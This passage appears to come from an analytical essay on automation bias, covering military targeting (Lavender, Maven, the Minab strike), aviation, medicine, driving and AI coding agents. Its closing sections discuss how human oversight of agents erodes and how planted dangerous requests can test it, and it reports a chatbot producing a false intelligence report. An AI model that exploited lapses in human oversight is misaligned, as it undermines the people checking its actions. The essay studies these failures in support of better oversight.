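Petrov and the crew of the *Vincennes* both used their expectations to interpret what they saw. The crew expected an attack and misread an airliner's climb, while Petrov expected any attack to be much larger and doubted a warning of five missiles. Advice to trust their own judgement over the machine would therefore have helped Petrov but misled the crew. Petrov could also check the warning against ground radar, which did not share the satellites' weakness, whereas Patriot crews had little independent information to check against.

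### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The accident began when the airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), French investigators found that this led the autopilot to disconnect and the flight controls to switch to a mode called alternate law, which gives pilots less automatic protection. The captain had left the cockpit, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude.

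One of the pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the crew mostly kept it up. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, even though the airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the crew never mentioned it. It then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed was so low that the computer treated the readings as invalid. When a pilot lowered the nose a little, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so to a confused crew the right action seemed to set off the alarm. Kahn and colleagues blame a combination of human error and poor design, including a flurry of alerts that made it very hard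 to recognise what was happening.

The accident is closer to the sudden handover that Bainbridge described than to a commission error, because the crew did not accept bad advice. Flying's *The Final Chapter* reports that the investigators linked almost all the events to the crew's training and expectations. The co-pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, so it is hard to call the case deskilling, which means losing a skill one once had. A longer warning might not have saved them, since they had several minutes and never worked out what was wrong.

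### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events from trading records. An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 index. The firm set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

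During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, a program selling stock-index futures sold faster as trading volume rose, because its designers had assumed that high volume meant plenty of buyers. But high-speed trading programs were raising the volume by buying the contracts and quickly selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and kept only about 200. The selling program sold faster in response, and the price fell by more than 5 percent in about four and a half minutes. Each program was following its rules, and the trades happened too fast for any person to track.

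Software at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. Five seconds is hardly enough time for people to think, so the pause probably worked mainly by letting buy orders build up while nobody could sell.

Pauses did not help everywhere. Many firms' trading systems also stopped automatically when prices moved too far, which left some individual shares with almost no buyers, and a few sold for a cent. The futures exchange's pause stopped all trading in the contract, whereas a firm that paused alone only removed its own orders. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades, but a flash war could not be undone this way.

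### Rates, hindsight and the last person involved

Even exact accident records do not give a failure rate. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in Iraq, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft, a rate the Army considered unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the same two shootings also amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. Neither figure measures how often operators accepted a wrong classification. Many of the sorties never came near a Patriot battery, and crews may have accepted a wrong classification without firing.

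Investigators can also mistake ordinary behaviour for the cause of an accident. Suppose crews accept 1,000 classifications without checking them, and 998 are right but the other two lead to accidents. Investigators will correctly find that nobody checked before the accidents, but the same was true of the 998 cases that ended well. To learn how much checking would have helped, they would have to examine uneventful shifts too.

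Once people know how an event ended, the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown for not aborting the interceptor in flight, saying there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Blaming the director would have made that person a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for someone who takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails.

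The *Vincennes* inquiry shows that investigators do not always blame the last person to act. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, drawing on early leaks, reported that the blame had fallen on the sailors, not on Aegis. But the final report found no negligence, and the Department of Defense ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure issued by Central Command. Crowe put most of the responsibility on Iran. However, the US military was investigating its own ship and had reasons to protect both its crew and an expensive new system. Iran, which could best have provided the flight recorders and wreckage, did not take part.

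Recorded data are the best protection against faulty memory. Several members of the *Vincennes* crew sincerely but wrongly remembered the airliner descending. One recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but investigators found that the aircraft was at that altitude about half a minute after the missiles hit, when it was falling. Without the tapes, the inquiry might well have concluded that the airliner had been diving towards the ship. No comparable public record exists for the 2026 strike on the school in Minab, or for the Chinese ship that, according to Keating, US forces nearly boarded because of a false AI-assisted report.

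Hawley warned the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so hindsight about the 2003 shootings cannot explain his warning. A senior member of the team that investigated the shootings later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of error such systems will produce, and says they are very weak at predicting how many there will be or when. The Army has since added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the software's classifications. But in tests of later Patriot software, crews still made such mistakes, particularly when events did not follow the script.

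## Reports on AI targeting in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

The investigators who studied the *Vincennes* had recordings of the ship's data. Outsiders studying AI-assisted strikes in recent wars have mostly had to rely on anonymous officers' accounts, leaks from unpublished inquiries, monitors' death counts and official denials. They can learn much more from these sources about the results of a strike than about the minutes before it, when somebody accepted or rejected a recommendation.

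A mistaken strike can come from automation bias, bad data or command policy. One way to tell them apart is to ask what a careful reviewer with plenty of time would have done. If she would have stopped the strike using easily available information, the real reviewer probably relied too much on the software or had too little time. If everything she could consult repeated the same error, the cause was bad data. If she would have seen the risk and still approved the strike because the rules allowed it, the cause was policy. A strike can have more than one of these causes.

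### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine*, an outlet run by Israelis and Palestinians. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10 percent were wrong. It then allowed officers to act on Lavender's list without examining the evidence behind each name.

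The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to verify targets independently. The denial about prediction is hard to accept as worded. *The Guardian* reported later that month that the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had explained in a 2023 lecture how the unit used machine learning to find unknown Hamas members who resembled known ones. The claim about verification is harder to test, because officers may not have followed the rule.

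Abraham's sources are good evidence that 20-second approvals happened, since they described their own work and had little reason to invent something that made them look bad. But they can't establish the average approval time, because officers disturbed by the work were more likely to talk to a reporter, and six people could not have seen how every unit worked throughout the war.

What officers checked probably mattered more than the 20 seconds they spent checking, although the 20 seconds have attracted the most attention. Confirming that a target is a man reveals an error only if the software has picked a woman. Abraham's sources described other mistakes that this check could not reveal, in which the man was a police officer, shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old telephone. The chance that a check reveals an error (q in the checking rule) was close to zero for most errors,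 so an officer who spent 20 minutes confirming that a voice was male would have caught few more of them than one who spent 20 seconds.

A proper check would have taken far more staff time. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would have taken 37,000 hours, or about three months for 50 officers working eight hours a day. Most of this time pressure was what Amoroso and colleagues call induced, because commanders could have accepted the delay or struck fewer people.

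If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. However, the army did not attack everyone on the list, and the error rate would have changed with the score that commanders required before treating someone as a target. One of Abraham's sources said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked people with lower scores because their superiors were demanding more. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2024 that the army had once required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one at the start of the war.

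Some scholars read the *Post*'s reporting as evidence that the confidence thresholds commanders accepted mattered more than operators' haste. A hypothetical example shows how that could be true. Suppose a strict cut-off produces 5,000 names, of which 5 percent, or 250, are wrong. A looser one adds 15,000 names, of which 25 percent are wrong, bringing the total number of wrong names to 4,000. Reviewers who caught half of them would still miss 2,000, eight times as many as the strict list contained without any review.

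Abraham's sources also said that early in the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. Correctly identifying the militant would not have prevented those deaths. The military replied that it does not carry out strikes when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. It told the *Post* that its AI tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced collateral damage. Outsiders would need its records of approved and rejected targets to check this.

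If the officers are right, policy explains more than automation bias does. An officer with permission to accept a whole list may do so without being biased towards the machine, and may even distrust it, as Israeli personnel did in the study that Shereshevsky describes. If the military is right that analysts had to verify each target, the 20-second approvals broke its rules, and over-reliance by individual officers becomes a more likely explanation. In either case, the software supplied names faster than human analysts could have, and its scores gave commanders an easy way to get more names.

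### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to have software detect people and vehicles in drone footage. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data analytics company Palantir took over. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven reached a base used by US special forces in Somalia in December 2017.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses that date to divide the records of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, into the two years before Maven arrived and the two years after. The Intercept co-published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The table takes its counts from Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and adds the rate of deaths per 100 strikes.

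| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for the other 19. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance, because it is based on about 9 harmful strikes in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one.

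The timing also makes it hard to attribute the extra strikes to Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". US forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. According to Amnesty International figures in a 2019 AFP story carried by SpaceWar, US forces made 34 strikes from the designation to the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018. Both work out to just under four a month, so the pace barely changed in Maven's first year.

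The pace did jump later, to 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019. Maven could have contributed, since one of its aims was to find more targets. But the "before" period in Shabibi's comparison includes more than a year under the old rules, while all of the "after" period falls under the new ones, so the comparison would have shown a rise even without Maven.

The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* quotes a drone pilot and strike analyst who served in Somalia as saying there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". He said that a strike in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions, such as the absence of civilians, and that there were fewer conditions in Africa. He is one anonymous source, but his account agrees with the public change in the rules. Maven's integration lead, who spoke to Manson under his own name, likewise called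 Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived tally covering the whole campaign, estimates that US actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces had confirmed five. Airwars includes a death in its estimate if two or more credible sources report it and US forces were probably active nearby, or if the US confirms it. Local reports can wrongly attribute a death to US forces, and deaths in remote places may go unreported. If reporting improved after 2017, some of the increase would reflect better counting. US Africa Command denied that the strikes Amnesty examined had killed any civilians.

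Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the rise, and says its role is "nigh impossible" to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi also makes a narrower, better-supported claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. These records do not support that claim, but they do not refute it either, because deaths might have risen further without the software. A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes conducted without it under the same rules, but the records needed for that are classified.

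Manson also reported that the first Maven models detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. A detector that misses most objects mainly causes omission errors. It harms civilians only if it also flags the wrong things, or if people misjudge what it correctly flags.

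A misjudgement of that kind may have happened in Syria in 2019, during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi recounts that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. On Barakat's account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but a person wrongly decided that it was a threat, a decision that might not have been needed without Maven's detection.

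### Maven's part in the campaign against Iran

By 2026 Maven did much more than detect vehicles. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons to use against them. Staff could therefore take a target from detection to the strike order in one system, without moving it by hand between separate programs. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle News, a news aggregator.

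The campaign's pace, more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in a month, is consistent with what the Army had hoped Maven would make possible. But it does not show how many recommendations officers rejected or how carefully they reviewed the rest. Cooper's statement does not settle this either, since human officers also approved Lavender's names, taking 20 seconds for each.

### The school at Minab

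The building hit in the Minab strike had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Satellite images show that by 2016 at the latest, about a decade before the strike, it was separate from the compound and had become a school. According to an essay on the website of the Dutch group Palestina Komitee, CNN found that a US Defense Intelligence Agency database still classified it as a military facility. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times* and Bloomberg, reported that the agency had fallen behind in replacing its old target database and that the military missed a note saying the site was a school.

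On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit Iran's Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the causes in September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. The Pentagon had severely cut its office for protecting civilians, and staff relied on an AI system for work that used to take human analysts hours. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon's Maven AI system had recommended the school site as a target.

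Estimates of the number killed range from 150 to 180. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* gives at least 150, Klare gives over 170, and the blogger msukhareva gives 165 to 180. Airwars (2026) has the best documented count. Its researchers used dozens of sources to identify victims by name and rebuilt family trees to connect siblings and parents. They recorded at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths. Since Airwars' figure is a minimum, the higher estimates do not contradict it. Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead.

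The US government has released very little about the attack. President Trump blamed Iran, and by June the US had admitted only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports, citing officials involved in the inquiry, that US officials knew within hours that the military was responsible. PressTV is Iranian state media and has an interest in this claim, but AP (2026) had also reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately.

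The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. CNN found that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Truthdig's opinion piece *Release the Minab Report* claims that the Pentagon has finished the inquiry and is withholding it from Congress. O'Connor reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

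The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require, and the finding concerns the legality of the attack and does not settle what the software contributed. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led US Central Command, said in October that he believed AI had helped with targeting but a human had made the final decision, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Petraeus did not take part in the campaign, and human approval is compatible with almost every explanation of the strike, including automation bias.

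Nobody has publicly established which AI models were involved. Maven reportedly included Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Truthdig raised the possibility in its headline that xAI's Grok played a part. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. An outdated entry in a trusted database could mislead any of these models or a person, so which model was involved matters less than it might seem.

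### Bad data, over-reliance or both

The evidence for bad data is the strongest. The missiles apparently went where planners had aimed them, and the error was in the description of the building. In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that humans were responsible (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. Both accounts are true if people failed to update an entry for ten years and software then used it to recommend a strike.

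Human planners without Maven could have chosen the same building from the same database. They might also have taken longer over it, or never have reached it on the first day. An outdated entry does no harm until someone acts on it, and a faster system acts on more of them. If one entry in 200 were wrong, a campaign that struck 300 targets would hit one or two such sites, and a campaign that struck 13,000 would hit 65. (The error rate is hypothetical.)

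Whether the strike also shows automation bias depends on what the reviewers could see. If they could easily have checked the note about the school or a recent satellite image but accepted the recommendation without looking, they made a commission error much like those in the cockpit experiments. If their screens showed only the old entry and old images, checking them again would have led to the same mistake. Bloomberg's phrase "over-reliance on AI" could describe either situation.

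Policy contributed in both cases, because commanders and political leaders decided how fast to strike and how many people would work on protecting civilians. Cutting that office removed people who might have found the school by other means, such as a public map. Targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could also help by automatically comparing targets with services like Google Maps and flagging doubtful sites for a person to examine. Blaming AI in general would therefore be a mistake, since one program may have sped up the error and another could have caught it.

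A Ukrainian developer quoted by Air Force Times said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Better image recognition would reduce this problem. At Minab, however, a perfect detector would have found a building at the location listed in the database. It would have helped only if someone had also used it to check the building's current purpose against recent images.

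An Al Jazeera investigation raised the possibility that US forces struck the school deliberately. msukhareva, who consulted an unnamed military expert, argues against this. The outdated database entry explains the strike without any intention to kill children, and reporting by CNN and Bloomberg supports that explanation. Still, only the inquiry's records could show what each person who approved the target knew.

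### What leaked findings can bear

Officials involved in the Minab inquiry have probably seen records that outsiders cannot see, so they know more than the former officers who gave opinions in March. But officials who leak choose what to disclose, and many have reasons to prefer one explanation. Blaming AI helps the people who approved the target. Blaming an old database helps the software's supplier and the officers who promoted it, and blaming staff cuts hurts the political leaders who ordered them. The finding that several things went wrong at once is more believable because it doesn't especially help any of these groups.

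Leaked findings also lose detail as others repeat them. Erfan's headline is that the Pentagon blames AI, but the article lists over-reliance on AI as one of four contributing causes. Dozens of outlets carried the September findings, but they all relied on the same Bloomberg investigation. Anyone with satellite images can check that the building had been a separate school since 2016, so readers can be nearly certain of that. They can also be fairly confident that the database was out of date. It is much less certain how far over-reliance on AI contributed, because that depends on the judgement of officials whose reasoning nobody has published.

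Even a complete inquiry into Minab would cover only one strike. The Pentagon could estimate how many other sites on the list had outdated entries by checking a random sample of the 13,000 targets against current information, whether or not anyone had complained about those strikes.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. CNN revealed the episode that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

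*“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter article based on the CNN story, reports that the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret signals intelligence. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Forces prepared to intercept the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it and called the operation off.

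This is the clearest case of a machine introducing an error. The manifest may have been accurate, whereas at Minab the software apparently passed on a mistake that people had made years before. The analyst seems to have made a commission error by accepting the chatbot's answer, but nobody has published the analyst's question. If the question suggested that the cargo might be nuclear, the chatbot's answer may simply have followed that suggestion. It is also unclear whether the analyst had the expertise to recognise the material without help.

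The officers who prepared the boarding did not know they were relying on AI. They had a report in the usual format, which normally means that a trained person has weighed the evidence. Suppose officers expect one finished report in 100 to be seriously wrong, but one chatbot answer in ten. Under the checking rule, if they don't know that a chatbot supplied the central claim, they will underestimate the value of checking it by a factor of ten. The air-warfare officer on the *Vincennes* made a similar inference when he accepted altitude reports from colleagues he knew to be reliable.

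Policy made such a mistake more likely. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had released a strategy to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* relays CNN's finding that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. A rule requiring every report to disclose its use of AI might have prompted the closer look before any aircraft took off, but it would become less effective once nearly every report carried the notice.

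The evidence for the incident is reasonably good, but some details have fewer sources than others. Four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship, according to extracts from its story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said aircraft were in the air. A single source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

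The Jerusalem Post's retelling of CNN's story changes who found the error. It says a special operations analyst discovered it, but CNN reported that an analyst at that command wrote the report and other officials uncovered the problem. The difference matters for judging human review, because in the Jerusalem Post's version the author's own unit caught the mistake, as a well-run unit should, while in CNN's it went through the system unnoticed until people were about to act on it.

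The remark about nearly starting a war is also a prediction about what China would have done. Brittiney V cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in November 2025, seized Chinese-made components they believed were bound for Iran's missile program, and let the ship continue. That operation did not lead to a war, although the ship may not have been Chinese.

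Officials caught the error and stopped the boarding with little time left, so human review can still work late in an operation. How often it works is unknown, because journalists hear about a false report only when someone discovers the error. If the forces had boarded the ship and found ordinary cargo, they might have concluded that the nuclear components had gone elsewhere and never questioned the chatbot.

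## Records of AI use in hospitals, cars and software work

Hospitals and software companies, unlike war reporters, have records of days when nothing went wrong. Some cover the same people for months or years, so they can help show whether the over-reliance that psychologists find in hour-long experiments fades, persists or grows.

### Colonoscopy on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres switched it on only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations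 without it.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the software. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients instead of 145.

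A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, and much else changed in this case. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take patients off their waiting lists, and their total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the fall, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not test whether the doctors were hurrying. *Augmentation or erosion* adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if chance had raised those centres' rates that autumn.

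On the days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. If they had merely come to rely on the software, their results with it would probably have been better. A change in patients or workload would explain a fall both with and without AI, as would a loss of vigilance that the software only partly offset. Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that trials may exaggerate the benefit of such software if the doctors in the unaided group are used to working with it.

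In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three phases and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

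Neither group's rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its rate before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' results are consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software.

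That would make the decline a lapse of attention more than a loss of ability. A lapse also seems likelier after three months in people with an average of 28 years' experience. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) complicates this explanation, because it found no decline in detection without AI at a Japanese hospital. The hospital had the software in half of its examination rooms for three years, so AI and unaided examinations ran side by side, as in Poland. Three years of added experience could have hidden a small loss.

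In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors may practise spotting growths less because they are attending to other things, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. The Polish data can't be used to test this. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and it can't support much more than that. Whether attention or ability has declined would matter to an air-defence unit that lost its software, because analysts whose attention had slipped might recover within days, while those who had lost the skill would need retraining.

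### Radiologists and blood clots

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 389 radiologists in a US hospital system that introduced software to flag blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of its flags in the first year and 12 percent by the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the software found no clot, they disagreed 2 to 3 percent of the time throughout the period.

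Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the drop could reflect learning or automation bias. Radiologists had few chances to learn from repeat scans, since only 3.8 percent of patients had another within 30 days. Whether an 88 percent acceptance rate is too high depends on how many flags are right. Suppose 150 patients in 1,000 have a clot and the software finds 132 of them. If it also wrongly flags 14 percent of the healthy patients, roughly the average for software of this kind, it raises 119 false alarms. Barely half of its flags are then right, and accepting 88 percent of them would be too trusting. If it wrongly flags only 2 percent, it raises 17 false alarms and 89 percent of its flags are right, so the same acceptance rate could be reasonable.

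The number of these scans that each radiologist read nearly doubled over the period, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, and patients' death rates hardly changed. The increase in work coincided with the increase in agreement, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Reading ten scans a month is only part of a radiologist's job, so the figure is a weak measure of how rushed they were.

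Individual radiologists varied widely around these averages. Even after years of use, some rejected half of the flags and others almost none. It is also hard to identify the careful ones by how often they inspected an alert. Those who moved the pointer over 26 percent of alerts agreed with the software most often, 91 percent of the time. Agreement was 81 percent both for those who inspected 8 percent of alerts this way and for those who inspected 45 percent. The 8 percent group may have been ignoring the software, and the 45 percent group may have been checking it.

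Doctors' statements about medical AI are a poor guide to how they use it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about software that flags bleeding in the skull, only 2 of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted the software when it contradicted their first impression, but no one compared their answers with their actual decisions.

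*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a study in Kenya in which physicians separately judged whether the advice was right. They reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics where a language model commented on clinicians' notes. They judged 115 of its recommendations actively harmful, and 67 of those (58 percent) appeared in the final record. But in 118 other cases, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was fully removed in the final record. By simple count the model probably did more good than harm, though the count doesn't reflect how serious each case was.

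### Drivers who stop watching

Driver-assistance systems steer and brake but require the driver to keep watching the road, which puts a person on the loop, often for hours at a time. According to Kahn and colleagues' report on automation bias, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration examined nearly 1,000 crashes in connection with Tesla's Autopilot. The agency found that foreseeable misuse by the driver had played an apparent part in at least 13 fatal crashes, and concluded that the design was "not sufficient to maintain drivers' engagement".

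A driver's time to react depends on when she looks up. At 110 kilometres an hour a car covers about 31 metres a second, so a stationary lorry that comes into view 200 metres ahead leaves six and a half seconds, which is ample for someone watching the road. A driver who spends the first five seconds reading a message has only one and a half left. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had already ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel.

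Knowing the product well did not prevent over-reliance. Weeks before that crash, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot and wrote in an email that he had missed motorway exits while "immersed in emails or calls". Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which drivers began to misuse or misunderstand such systems after only a few trips.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and changed how they monitor drivers through a software update. The update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when the driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla required no training, and drivers could skip the written summary. The agency opened a new investigation into the feature and the update in April 2024.

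Like other accident records, these investigations can't show how often drivers looked away and got home safely, or how many accidents the system prevented.

### Coding agents and the approve button

Software developers now use AI agents that edit files and run commands on their computers. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user told it not to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of millions of interactions to examine how users' approval habits changed with experience. The Decoder reported that new users let the agent take all actions without asking in about 20 percent of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, the figure was over 40 percent among users with 750 or more sessions.

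Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. (A turn is a stretch of work between two messages from the user.) Automatic approval can lead to more interruptions, because users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad one instead of refusing it beforehand. Experienced users had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, so the rise in interruptions doesn't establish that they supervised the agent more closely overall. Some of the growth in automatic approval may also be due to dropout, since people who had poor results with the agent are less likely to reach their 750th session.

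Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 users were approving 97 percent of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. But the same population of users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks, so people evidently read some of what it shows them. They have more reason to read a plan because it determines the next hour's work, while a request to run one more command usually delays something they already want.

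### Telling trust from inattention

A team can approve 97 percent of an AI agent's requests whether it supervises the agent very well or not at all. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. One team reads them all and rejects 30, including 18 of the dangerous ones. Another team rejects 30 at random and probably catches at most one dangerous request. Both teams approve 97 percent. An evaluator can distinguish them only by knowing which requests were dangerous, either by auditing a sample of approvals afterwards or by planting dangerous requests and counting how many of those each team rejects.

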